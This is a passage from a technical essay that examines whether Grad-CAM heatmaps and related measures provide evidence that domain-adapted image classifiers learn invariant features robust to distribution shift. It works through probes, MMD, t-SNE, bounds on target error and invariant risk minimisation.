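| Overlap, threshold at 15% of the maximum | 0.50 | 1 |
| Overlap, threshold at 60% of the maximum | 1 | 1 |
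| Energy in the box | 0.67 | 1 |
| Pointing game | Hit | Hit |
| Attention-IoU | 0.92 | 1 |

Attention-IoU also rewards broad coverage. In the earlier example of a bus that fills 10 cells, an even map over the whole bus scores 1, but a map confined to the 2 cells with the doors scores 0.5. Authors should therefore choose the measure before they see the maps.

Serianni and colleagues tested Attention-IoU on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50% to 100% of the training images. For each version, they trained 20 networks and compared their maps with the outlines of the birds. From the least to the most biased version, the average score fell from 0.72 to 0.42 and worst-group accuracy from 81% to 21%. These are relative falls of 42% and 74%, although they write that the two declines almost exactly mirror each other in proportion. The score did fall as the bias increased,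 but in this dataset the shortcut lies beside the object. They acknowledge that the measure can't separate two cues in the same place.

They also used it to compare maps for different attributes in CelebA. Blond hair and wavy hair have similar correlations with the label "male" in the dataset, but the networks' maps for "male" were closer to those for blond hair than to those for wavy hair. This suggests that a network may link two attributes more strongly than one would expect from their labels alone.

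A different approach, OSCAR, compares whole models without using masks. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) uses three models trained on images from the same dataset. The test model is the one suspected of using a shortcut. The baseline learns the same task from data in which a sensitive attribute, such as sex, doesn't predict the label. The attribute model learns to predict the attribute itself. OSCAR divides each image into regions, ranks the regions by their average value in each model's map, and takes each region's median rank over the test set. If the test model's ranking resembles the attribute model's more than the baseline would explain, the test model may be using the attribute as a shortcut.

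One of OSCAR's statistics is a partial correlation, which removes the similarity that both models share with the baseline. If T, S and B are the rankings from the test, attribute and baseline models, the usual formula is

r(T, S | B) = (r(T, S) − r(T, B) · r(S, B)) / √((1 − r(T, B)²)(1 − r(S, B)²)).

Suppose r(T, B) is 0.6 and r(S, B) is 0.5. A correlation of 0.3 between the test and attribute models gives a partial correlation of 0, because the baseline accounts for all of it. A correlation of 0.7 would give a partial correlation of about 0.58.

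Achara and colleagues applied OSCAR to CelebA, chest X-rays and brain scans. They report that its correlations were stable across training runs and rose with the strength of the shortcut in the training data. Rescaling the maps also doesn't change the rankings.

In domain adaptation, the third model could predict the domain instead of sex. But the baseline model would then need labelled images from both domains, which aren't available in unsupervised adaptation. A fixed region also has to show roughly the same thing in every image. This is a reasonable assumption for brain scans, but not for photographs, where an object such as a dog can appear anywhere.

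### Training runs and a fair comparison

Two networks with the same architecture and training data usually end up with different weights, because training starts from random weights and takes the images in random order. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging*, a 2020 paper, compared maps from two independently trained copies of the network InceptionV3 and found considerable differences with every method it tested. When it compared InceptionV3 with a different architecture, DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM's maps were more similar than those of any other method.

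Grad-CAM's coarse grid may magnify small differences between runs. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) points out that changing one cell of a 10 × 10 feature map can noticeably alter the enlarged map. This alone could make the before-and-after maps of a single image differ.

Averages over many images are much steadier. In Serianni and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment, the average score had a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.03 across training runs. If the standard deviation is 0.02, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.02, or about 0.03. A change of seed could therefore easily explain a gain of 0.03 after adaptation, but not a gain of 0.30.

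A fair comparison could work as follows:

1. Before drawing any maps, the authors fix the images, the class, the layer and the measure. The images could be the whole test set or a random sample of several hundred.
2. They train several adapted and several unadapted models with different seeds, using the same architecture.
3. They measure how much the maps differ between adapted and unadapted models, and also between pairs of unadapted models.
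4. They print examples chosen at random, with both models' predictions and a common colour scale.

The baseline is the difference between the maps of two unadapted models. With Attention-IoU, for example, the average similarity between maps from adapted and unadapted models might be 0.70. If the similarity between two unadapted models is 0.71, adaptation has hardly changed the maps beyond the usual variation, but if it is 0.95, adaptation has changed them much more. Comparing the maps with the mask then shows whether they moved towards the object.

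Five models of each kind are enough for a simple statistical test. There are 252 ways to divide ten models into two groups of five. If adaptation makes no difference and the models are independent, the chance that the adapted group has the highest average score of all 252 possible groups is 1 in 252, or about 0.4%. More images make each model's average more precise, but don't replace training more models.

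Source-free adaptation needs a different baseline because the adapted model starts from the unadapted model's weights. A fresh training run may differ from the original more than the adapted model does, which would hide a real effect of adaptation. A better baseline is a copy of the original model that trains for the same number of additional steps without the adaptation loss.

### Models with known shortcuts

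Even a fair comparison may not reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained models to estimate age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and identify dog breeds, after adding a shortcut to the training images of one class. The shortcut was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

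To confirm that a model used the shortcut, they added the tag, stripes or blur to images the model had not assigned to that class and counted how often its prediction switched to the class. They called a model spurious if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every shortcut and class. They trained five models of each kind with different seeds.

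They tested four methods that produce pixel-level maps, namely the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. They did not test Grad-CAM. To compare maps, they used a measure of visual similarity called SSIM, on which they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They applied it in three ways:

- The known spurious signal detection measure compares a spurious model's map of an image that contains the shortcut with an ideal map that highlights only the shortcut. A high value is good.
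- The cause-for-concern measure compares maps from spurious and normal models on images without the shortcut. A high value is bad, because the maps would not alert anyone to the problem.
- The false alarm measure compares maps from normal and spurious models on images with the shortcut. A high value is bad, because a normal model would look as if it used the shortcut.

The table shows the range of averages over the three tasks when the shortcut was the hospital tag.

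| Measure | Gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal detection | 0.47–0.79 | 0.76–0.88 |
| Cause for concern | 0.32–0.42 | 0.64–0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.45–0.68 | 0.68–0.73 |

Guided Backpropagation was best at highlighting a known tag, but its maps were similar whether or not the model used the tag. That fits its earlier failure in the randomisation checks. False alarms were common with the other methods too. On the dog images, the plain gradient's maps resembled the ideal tag map slightly more for normal models (0.76) than for spurious ones (0.71). With the blurred background, all four methods had detection scores of only 0.13 to 0.35, even when the shortcut was known.

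The cause-for-concern results are harder to interpret. Values of 0.32 to 0.42 mean that maps from spurious and normal models looked quite different on ordinary images. But two normal models with different seeds might also have had quite different maps, and an engineer could not tell from an image without a tag that the tag was the reason. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods could not conclusively detect an unknown shortcut.

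They also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw only its predictions. Others also saw one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad maps, scores for how much the model relied on particular concepts (TCAV), or the training images that most influenced a prediction. In half of the conditions, the researchers had warned participants about possible shortcuts.

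| Median rating of a spurious model | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Only the TCAV group that received a warning clearly rejected the spurious model. The explanations did make people more cautious, since the median rating fell from 4 to 3, and unwarned people who saw SmoothGrad maps gave a normal model a 4. But 3 is a neutral rating, and a model that depends on a hospital tag or a stripe should not get a neutral rating.

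The study did not include Grad-CAM, so its scores can't be applied to Grad-CAM maps. But one of its lessons, that a map can't highlight a tag in an image without one, applies to any heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise engineers to use images that contain the suspected shortcut and to draw the map for the class the shortcut predicts.

Papers on domain adaptation usually show maps of target images, where the source domain's shortcut may be missing. If a classifier learned to recognise dogs from a watermark on the source photographs, its maps of sketches without watermarks could not highlight the watermark, before or after adaptation. Both sets of maps might highlight the dogs even if the classifier still relied on the watermark whenever one appeared.

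## Where the evidence lies and whether the features are invariant

The third premise of the argument is that if the evidence lies on the object, the model's features are invariant across domains. Suppose the first two premises are true, so that both maps correctly show which cells the class score came from, and adaptation did move the bright area from the grass to the dog. It still isn't clear what this implies about invariance, partly because papers use the word for different properties.

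### What "invariant" can mean

Write h for the features, the list of numbers that the head receives for a picture. In a network with global average pooling, these are the channel means. The word "invariant" can then describe any of the following:

- **Overall representation invariance.** The features have the same distribution in both domains: P(h | source) = P(h | target).
- **Representation invariance within each class.** The same holds for each class y taken separately: P(h | y, source) = P(h | y, target).
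- **Prediction invariance.** The model's output stays the same when only domain-specific properties of a picture change, as when a photograph of a dog becomes a sketch of the same dog.
- **A stable link between features and label.** The same feature values imply the same label probabilities in both domains: P(y | h, source) = P(y | h, target).

Where the evidence lies in an image does not determine whether the features are invariant, and an example with a single feature that is always 0 or 1 is enough to show this. Suppose the only classes are dog and guitar.

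| | Unequal class frequencies | Swapped classes |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Dog = 1, guitar = 0; 80% dogs | Dog = 1, guitar = 0; 50% dogs |
| Target | Dog = 1, guitar = 0; 20% dogs | Dog = 0, guitar = 1; 50% dogs |
| Same distribution overall? | No | Yes |
| Same distribution within each class? | Yes | No |
| Stable link to the label? | Yes | No, it is reversed |

With swapped classes, the feature is perfectly invariant overall, yet a head trained on the source would be wrong about every target picture.

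Papers on domain adaptation usually use "invariance" to mean overall representation invariance, as in the condition quoted earlier from the CADTrans paper. That paper also requires a small source error, which rules out useless features such as a constant. *Simultaneous Deep Transfer Across Domains and Tasks* (2015) uses a more practical definition, in which features are invariant if a classifier trained on them cannot distinguish the domains. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, use the term "functional domain invariance", but they also define it as a feature distribution that does not change.

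The 2015 paper also warned that matching the overall distributions does not guarantee that the classes match. Some later methods therefore use class information. In one variant of adversarial training, the domain classifier receives the class along with the features. CADTrans pulls difficult target pictures towards easier ones of the same class. It uses predicted labels because the true ones are missing.

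Ma and colleagues conflate two of the meanings of invariance. They argue that CAMO's causal features should be independent of the type of disaster, and that this independence "ensures" a stable link to the label. The swapped classes are a counterexample, because the feature there is independent of the domain but its link to the label is reversed. The stability comes instead from their separate assumption that the label depends only on the causal features and unrelated noise.

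### Two channels that cancel

In a network with pooling and a linear head, the channels affect the score and each cell of the map only through their weighted sum. If the activations change by amounts Dₖ(i, j) such that

Σₖ wₖ(c) · Dₖ(i, j) = 0 in every cell,

the map and the score both stay exactly as they were.

Suppose a network has two channels, with weights of +1 and −1 for the class "dog". On a 2 × 2 grid, both channels are active only in the cell that contains the dog.

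| | Channel 1: activation (mean) | Channel 2: activation (mean) | Dog score | Map in the dog's cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 8 (2) | 4 (1) | 2 − 1 = 1 | (8 − 4)/4 = 1 |
| Sketch | 28 (7) | 24 (6) | 7 − 6 = 1 | (28 − 24)/4 = 1 |

The features are (2, 1) for photographs and (7, 6) for sketches. The maps and scores are identical, but anyone with access to the features can identify the domain every time by checking whether channel 1 is above 4.

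Real networks have a lot of room for such differences. ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels in its last layer, and PACS has seven classes. The seven class scores are weighted sums of the channels, so the features can vary in at least 2,048 − 7 = 2,041 independent ways without changing any score. Printing the maps for all seven classes would not reveal these differences either.

In *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, Sevetlidis (2026) proves a general version of this result. A model's predictions determine a property of its features only if every permitted combination of feature extractor and head that makes those predictions has the property. To illustrate this, Sevetlidis appended the domain label to the features of trained classifiers and gave it no weight in the head, so the predictions could not change. But a separate classifier's accuracy at identifying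 the domain from the features rose from 66.7% to 100% on Office-Home and from 94.9% to 100% on PACS.

The appended label is deliberately artificial, so the experiment shows only what is possible. The starting figure for PACS is more informative about ordinary networks. Before the label was added, the features already revealed a picture's style 95% of the time. A Grad-CAM map contains some information that the predictions lack, because it depends on where the channels are active, but a channel with zero weight contributes nothing to it.

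A defender of the heatmaps can reply that none of this matters for classification, because the head subtracts one channel from the other, which cancels the difference between the domains and gives a dog score of 1 in both. On this view, if the goal is a classifier that works on sketches, there is no reason to care what else the features contain.

This is a good reply, but it replaces the original claim that the features are invariant with a claim that the predictions are. The maps would also be unnecessary, since the scores on the photograph and the sketch already show that the prediction is the same. And the cancellation depends on this head and these two domains. A new head for another task might weight both channels positively, and a woodcut might raise channel 1 without raising channel 2.

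### Shape and texture in the same cell

Heatmaps don't establish that predictions are invariant either. Suppose one channel responds to the dog's shape and another to its fur texture. On a photograph, both have an activation of 4 in the dog's cell and 0 elsewhere. One model gives all its weight to the shape channel and the other to the texture channel. On a sketch, the shape channel responds as before, but the texture channel has an activation of only 0.04, from some pencil shading. The guitar class scores 0.5 on both pictures.

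| | Shape model | Texture model |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph: dog score | 1 | 1 |
| Photograph: map in the dog's cell | 1 | 1 |
| Sketch: dog score | 1 | 0.01 |
| Sketch: map in the dog's cell, before rescaling | 1 | 0.01 |
| Sketch: map in the dog's cell, after rescaling | 1 | 1 |
| Sketch: prediction | Dog | Guitar |

The two models have the same map on the photograph, but only the shape model's prediction stays correct when the domain changes to a sketch. The raw map values for the sketch would distinguish the models, because the texture model responds only faintly. But the usual rescaling brightens that response to full strength, so the two heatmaps for dog are identical even on the sketch.

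Adaptation can also produce a model that classifies correctly in both domains without any invariant features. Suppose training on unlabelled sketches adds a channel that responds to pencil shading on animals, alongside the one for fur, and both have positive weights for dog. The map highlights the dog in every photograph and every sketch, but the fur channel produces it in photographs and the shading channel produces it in sketches. A flat cartoon dog with neither fur nor shading would activate neither channel.

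### How much networks rely on texture and colour

The shape–texture example would matter little if real networks rarely used texture. In 2019, Geirhos and others tested networks on pictures like the cat with elephant skin described earlier, and concluded that networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture. More recent work has substantially weakened this conclusion.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the texture in the 2019 pictures covered the background as well as the object, and also carried colour and bits of outline. They weakened one cue at a time instead of making two cues compete. They cut pictures into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt local shape, applied a smoothing filter to reduce texture, and converted to greyscale to remove colour. The table shows how much of the original accuracy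 remained.

| | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Local shape seems to matter most, but the experiment suppressed shape more strongly than texture. By Burgert and colleagues' own measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. They acknowledge that the transformations reduce cues without eliminating them. The comparison is good evidence against reliance on texture alone, but weaker evidence about how much more shape matters.

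Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that even people often could not recognise the textures in the 2019 pictures. Their new test uses separate pictures for shape and texture, and measures how highly a network ranks the right class among all its classes. A standard ResNet-50 had a texture bias of 0.49 on this test, where 0.5 means no bias, compared with 0.77 on the old test. Several versions of two large pretrained models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, were biased towards shape. Among 32 differently trained ResNet-50s, those that responded well to both cues tended to be more accurate on ordinary pictures.

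Kim and colleagues used ten classes with distinctive shapes, such as hourglass, and ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberry. The preference of 0.49 is an average over these classes, so we can't infer from it what the network uses to recognise a dog. Even so, the two papers together suggest that a model that uses only texture is an extreme case. A more typical network probably uses both shape and texture. If an adapted model does too, a map that covers the dog doesn't show how much of the model's score depends on the cue that changes between domains.

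The features a model relies on also depend on the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on medical and aerial images, and found that the medical models relied more on colour and the aerial ones more on texture. In images of stained tissue, the colour can vary between laboratories and is in the same pixels as the cells, so a Grad-CAM map that highlights the cells would not show whether the model relies on the stain.

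Such co-located cues are also a problem for a method that trains on heatmaps. Medina and colleagues train one model to predict the label and another to predict a known shortcut, and penalise overlap between the two models' Grad-CAM maps. This makes sense when the shortcut is in the background. In their coloured-digit experiments, though, the shortcut covers the digit itself. In CelebA, the label is hair colour and the shortcut is gender, and they acknowledge that both models will inevitably use some of the same pixels. They suggest that strict penalties can then penalise the label model for legitimately using hair, and recommend more tolerant ones.

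### Maps that change while the features stay the same

The map can also change a lot when the features don't change at all. Take a network with one channel and a head weight of 1 for dog, and three pictures that differ only in the position or size of the dog:

| Dog in the picture | Activations in the four cells | Channel mean | Dog score | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
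| Bottom right | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Fills the frame, weaker response | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |

The head receives the same number each time, but the maps for the first two pictures do not overlap, and the third map covers the whole grid. If source photographs are centred product shots and target photographs come from a webcam, this alone will make the maps differ between domains.

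Broader coverage of the object also doesn't necessarily mean more invariant features, because the broad map and the concentrated one come from identical pooled features. The feature maps before pooling do differ, so a claim of invariance should specify the layer. The usual claim is about the features that go into the head, and for that claim the position and spread of the map are irrelevant.

### Training a classifier to identify the domain

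A domain probe tests whether features are invariant much more directly than a Grad-CAM map does. An engineer freezes the adapted network, records its features for images from both domains, and trains a new classifier to predict the domain from those features. If the classifier predicts the domain accurately for images it has not seen, the features are not invariant.

In an early example from the 2015 paper, a probe was trained to tell Amazon pictures from webcam pictures, using 80 of each from the Office dataset, and tested on the rest. It was right 99% of the time with the original features and 56% with the adapted ones. This large drop is much better evidence of invariance than a few heatmaps.

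But a probe can only prove that features differ. Let d be the total variation distance between the two feature distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. With equal numbers of pictures from each domain, the best possible classifier has an accuracy of (1 + d)/2. A probe with accuracy a therefore shows, apart from sampling error, that

d ≥ 2a − 1.

An accuracy of 56% means d is at least 0.12. It could be much larger, because a more flexible probe, or one trained on more than 160 pictures, might have been more accurate.

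The accuracy of the domain classifier used in adversarial training can be misleading evidence of invariance, because the feature extractor was trained to defeat that particular classifier. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) reports an adversary whose accuracy had fallen to 49.0%, about the same as guessing. A new classifier with the same architecture, trained on the same data after the features were frozen, reached 56.0%. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), a simple logistic regression similarly recovered considerable information about attributes that adversarial training was supposed to suppress.

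A theorem in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) gives another reason for caution. It concerns a simplified network with frozen features, one trainable linear layer and two linear heads. Under its assumptions, the adversary can be equally accurate whether or not the layer has removed the unwanted information. A layer that keeps some of that information can even separate the main classes by a wider margin, so training may produce that layer instead.

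A probe can also predict the domain better than chance just because class frequencies differ. In the earlier example with 80% dogs in the source and 20% in the target, a probe could predict "source" for every dog and "target" for every guitar and be right 80% of the time, even though the feature contains only the class. Probing each class separately avoids this. It requires target labels, but researchers who report target accuracy already have them.

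A successful probe also doesn't show that the classifier uses the domain information, as the cancelling channels illustrate. This information is hard to remove completely. Sevetlidis trained networks on Waterbirds with a bottleneck that reduced the variation in their features to roughly two dimensions, from about 36 with ordinary training. A probe still identified the background with 82.1% balanced accuracy, compared with 88.7% for the ordinary networks.

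### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two sets of features without training a classifier. It uses a kernel k(a, b), a function that measures how similar two feature vectors are. If s and s′ are independent draws from the source features, and t and t′ from the target features, then

MMD² = E k(s, s′) + E k(t, t′) − 2 E k(s, t),

where E stands for the average. The result is large when pictures resemble others from their own domain more than pictures from the other domain.

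With a linear kernel, k(a, b) = a · b, the MMD is the distance between the average source features and the average target features. It misses any difference between the domains that doesn't change these averages. Suppose a feature is always 5 in the source, and is 0 or 10 with equal probability in the target. Both averages are 5, so the linear MMD is 0, even though the feature's value always identifies the domain.

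A Gaussian kernel, exp(−(a − b)²/2σ²), can detect this difference, but only if its width σ suits the data. For σ = 5, the three averages are 1, 0.57 and 0.61, and MMD² is about 0.35. For σ = 100, the kernel is close to 1 for every pair of values, and MMD² is about 0.000005. With a realistic number of pictures, nobody could distinguish that from zero. Methods such as CADTrans use several kernels partly to avoid depending on one width.

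Medina and colleagues report linear MMDs for Spawrious, a set of generated dog pictures in which the pairing of breeds and backgrounds changes between training and test. The MMD between environments was 19.12 for ordinary training, 3.60 for a method with a gradient reversal layer, and 2.79 for eX2L. These numbers cover many pictures and are better evidence than the accompanying plots, but they depend on the scale of the features. Dividing all the ordinary model's features by seven and multiplying its head's weights by seven would leave its predictions unchanged but lower its MMD below 2.79. A fair comparison has to put the features on a common scale.

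### Pairs of images that differ only in style

Probes and MMD compare whole collections of pictures, which may differ in content as well as style. A cleaner test uses pairs. An engineer takes a photograph x, makes a version g(x) that differs only in style, and measures how far the features move. Sevetlidis uses the average over pictures of

‖h(g(x)) − h(x)‖ / ‖h(x)‖,

with a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero.

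The same pair can test both representation invariance and prediction invariance. For the cancelling channels, the features move from (2, 1) to (7, 6), so the distance is √50 / √5, or about 3.2, but the dog score doesn't change. For the texture model, the dog score drops from 1 to 0.01 and the prediction flips.

If each picture's features stay the same when its style changes, the distribution of features over these pictures can't change either. The reverse isn't true, because a change of style could alter the features of individual pictures while leaving the overall distribution the same. Paired invariance is therefore stricter than an unchanged distribution, which is what most adaptation papers claim.

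The weakness of this test is its pairs. Converting a picture to greyscale is easy and preserves the outlines. Turning a photograph into a convincing sketch is much harder, and the conversion may distort the shape or leave marks that no real sketch would have. The 2019 shape–texture pictures were also made by automatic style transfer, and their problems suggest that similar ones could arise here. The test also covers only the style changes that someone thought to make.

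### Why t-SNE plots do not fill the gap

The t-SNE plots that adaptation papers print next to their heatmaps seem to show how far apart the source and target features are, which the heatmaps do not show. Ma and colleagues, for instance, infer from their plot that CAMO has the smallest gap between source and target of the models they compared.

For each picture, t-SNE uses the distances between features to calculate how likely every other picture is to be its neighbour. It then arranges points on a page so that their neighbour probabilities match the originals as closely as possible. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that this procedure discards the information needed to judge the size of a gap. Adding the same constant to every squared distance between two different points doesn't change which plots t-SNE can produce.

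Suppose the squared distance is 1 between pictures from the same domain and 9 between pictures from different domains, so pictures from different domains are three times as far apart. Adding 991 to every squared distance gives 992 and 1,000. The distances are now about 31.5 and 31.6, almost equal, but t-SNE can produce exactly the same plot. Bergam and colleagues also prove the reverse, that two datasets with nearly identical distances can have completely different plots.

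These results show what can happen, and some of the examples are contrived. In one, adding a single point at the centre of two high-dimensional clusters makes the clusters disappear from the plot. Bergam and colleagues review earlier proofs that t-SNE does display clusters that are sufficiently well separated. A plot that shows photographs and sketches in clearly separate groups is reasonable evidence that their features differ.

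Papers on adaptation rely on the opposite inference, from overlap in the plot to invariance, which is much less safe. Distances over 2,048 features mostly reflect the ones that vary most. A feature that differs by 0.1 between domains hardly affects these distances if hundreds of others vary by several units, so the two domains could overlap completely in the plot even if a probe could identify the domain from that one feature. Anyone who can draw the plot already has the features, so training a probe on them takes little extra work.

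### Concept-level attribution

Some explanation methods aim to identify what a network uses as well as where it is in the image. The best known is TCAV, mentioned earlier in the study of shortcuts that users had to detect. To test whether a dog classifier uses fur, an engineer collects pictures of fur and a set of random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at some layer. The direction that best separates them represents fur. For each dog picture, the engineer then calculates whether moving the activations slightly in that direction raises the dog score. The TCAV score is the share of dog pictures for which it does.

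The rate at which the dog score rises along a fur direction can distinguish the shape model from the texture model. Their head weights w on the shape and texture channels are (1, 0) and (0, 1) respectively, and a perfect fur direction is v = (0, 1). The rate is w · v, which is 0 for the shape model and 1 for the texture model, although the two have the same heatmaps on photographs.

But the answer depends on the examples. If most of the fur pictures also show animals' outlines, the direction might come out as (0.6, 0.8), giving positive rates of 0.6 and 0.8. With a linear head on pooled features, the rate is the same for every picture, so TCAV would give both models a score of 100% and no longer distinguish them. Reporting the rates themselves would help a little, as would choosing fur pictures without outlines.

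TCAV also requires someone to suspect fur already. One can instead draw each channel's weighted contribution separately and look at the pictures that activate the channel most. Like a Grad-CAM map, this shows where the evidence lies, and it also gives a clue about what the evidence is. But a person still has to name the pattern, and a channel may respond to several unrelated things.

Concept methods can therefore narrow down the explanation in a way that a heatmap can't. If an adapted model responds strongly to ears and hardly at all to fur, that is a good reason to expect it to work on sketches. But this result only shows what raises the score, and the ear channel may still respond differently to a photographed ear and a drawn one. The engineer has to check this by comparing the channel's responses in the two domains, using the probes, MMD or image pairs discussed earlier.

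## Do invariant features make a model robust?

The fourth premise is that a model with invariant features is robust to distribution shift. Even if the first three premises are true, so that the features have the same distribution in the source and target domains, the model may still do badly on the target domain. Good results there would not show how it does on other domains.

### A bound on the target error

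Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that motivates much of domain adaptation. It covers tasks with two classes. Let εₛ(f) and εₜ(f) be the shares of source and target pictures that a classifier f gets wrong. Leaving aside an allowance for sampling error, the bound is

εₜ(f) ≤ εₛ(f) + D/2 + λ*.

The first term is the source error, which training on labelled source pictures keeps low.

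The second term depends on the distance D between the domains, as measured by a chosen family of classifiers. Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some fraction of source pictures and some fraction of target pictures. D is twice the largest difference between these two fractions across all pairs of classifiers, and estimating it requires no labels.

The third term, λ*, is the error of the best joint classifier, which is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the family can reach.

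To prove the bound, let f* be the best joint classifier. The classifier f can be wrong on the target only where f* is wrong or the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most D/2 higher on the target than on the source, where they disagree only if one of them is wrong. The target error is therefore at most εₜ(f*) + D/2 + εₛ(f) + εₛ(f*), where the two f* terms sum to λ*. If the source error is 5%, D/2 is 10% and λ* is 4%, the target error is at most 19%.

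In an adapted network, the relevant classifiers are the possible heads on top of the features. Adversarial training lowers the source error and D, but its loss has no term that controls λ*. An engineer can't measure λ* either, because that requires target labels. Ben-David and colleagues call a small λ* the most relevant case for domain adaptation, and assuming one is reasonable for the original pictures, since people recognise dogs in both photographs and sketches. But a head receives only the features. If the extractor discards information needed to classify sketches, or gives sketched guitars the features of photographed dogs, λ* rises and no head can correct for this.

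### Aligned features with opposite labels

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which alignment raises λ* from 0 to its worst value. In the example, each input is a single number, and the feature extractor adds 1 to source inputs and subtracts 1 from target inputs.

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, evenly spread | −1 to 0 | 1 to 2 |
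| Positive inputs | Above −0.5 | Below 1.5 |
| Features, evenly spread | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Positive features | Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 |

On the original inputs, the rule "positive between −0.5 and 1.5" is right in both domains, so λ* is 0. The features have the same distribution in both domains, so D is also 0. But the two domains have opposite labels at every feature value, so any head trained on these features is wrong in exactly one domain at each value. Its error rates in the two domains therefore sum to 1, and a head that is perfect on the source misclassifies the entire target.

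The swapped classes in the previous section had the same reversal. This example also shows that the problem had a perfect solution until the extractor aligned the features.

A different extractor, which replaces each target input x with 2 − x, would have worked. The target features again spread evenly from 0 to 1, but now the positive ones are above 0.5, as in the source. Both extractors allow zero source error and leave a domain classifier at chance accuracy, so only target labels could show which one is right.

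The example is contrived, and real networks have some protection against such reversals. A sketched dog usually looks more like a photographed dog than a photographed guitar, so an extractor that starts from sensible features has a fair chance of matching the right classes. Zhao and colleagues also prove a second bound, in which the difference between the two domains' labelling rules replaces λ*. If the same features imply the same label in both domains, that difference is zero, and a low source error with matched features guarantees a low target error. The fourth premise is then true for this one target. But neither the heatmaps nor the domain classifier provides evidence for the extra assumption that the labelling rules agree.

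### When class frequencies differ

Matching the features can also force errors when no labels are reversed. Suppose positives make up 50% of the source and 90% of the target, and the features match perfectly. Any classifier then calls the same share q of pictures positive in both domains. In each domain, its error is at least the gap between q and the true share of positives, so

εₛ + εₜ ≥ |q − 0.5| + |0.9 − q| ≥ 0.4.

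For example, if half of the photographs show dogs, a head that classifies every photograph correctly will also label half of the sketches as dogs. If 90% of the sketches show dogs, the head must misclassify at least 40% of them.

If the total variation distance between the two feature distributions is d, the lower bound on the sum of the errors falls to 0.4 − d. A classifier can therefore be accurate in both domains only if its features differ between them, so a difference that a domain probe detects may be necessary for that accuracy.

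Zhao and colleagues prove a similar limit using a different measure of distance, but it is only about 0.07 in this example. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019), which is about groups of people instead of domains, has a result closer to the one above. If the features match perfectly, the error for at least one group is no less than half the difference in class frequencies, or 0.2 here.

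These limits don't apply to features that match only within each class, but such matching takes target labels, or good guesses at them.

Zhao and colleagues also tested for the effect by training small networks with a gradient reversal layer to transfer between three collections of digits with different class frequencies. In all four transfers, target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined. Accuracy on the source training data kept improving, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed the decline. The theory gives reason to expect such a decline, but it could also have come from the extractor matching the wrong digits with each other.

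### A stable link between features and label

Another approach is to learn features whose relationship to the label is stable across domains, instead of matching feature distributions. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that matching distributions can be the wrong goal even when a stable feature exists. In their example, one feature, X₁, determines the label up to some noise, and another, X₂, is an effect of the label. X₁ varies more in one domain than in another, so requiring matched distributions would rule it out even though it is the feature with the stable relationship to the label.

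Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses labelled data from several environments to look for features on which the same head is optimal in every environment. If grass predicts "cow" 80% of the time in one country and 90% in another, the best weight on grass differs, so features that include grass do not meet this condition.

Searching for such features directly is very hard, so the practical version minimises

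Σₑ (Rₑ + γ · gₑ²),

where Rₑ is the loss in environment e and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The number gₑ is how fast that loss would change if one multiplied all the model's outputs by a factor slightly above 1. If gₑ is not zero, rescaling the outputs would improve the model in that environment, so the shared head can't be the best one there.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested this on Colored MNIST, a set of red and green handwritten digits. The task is to tell low digits (0–4) from high ones (5–9), but 25% of the labels are deliberately wrong. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

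| | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
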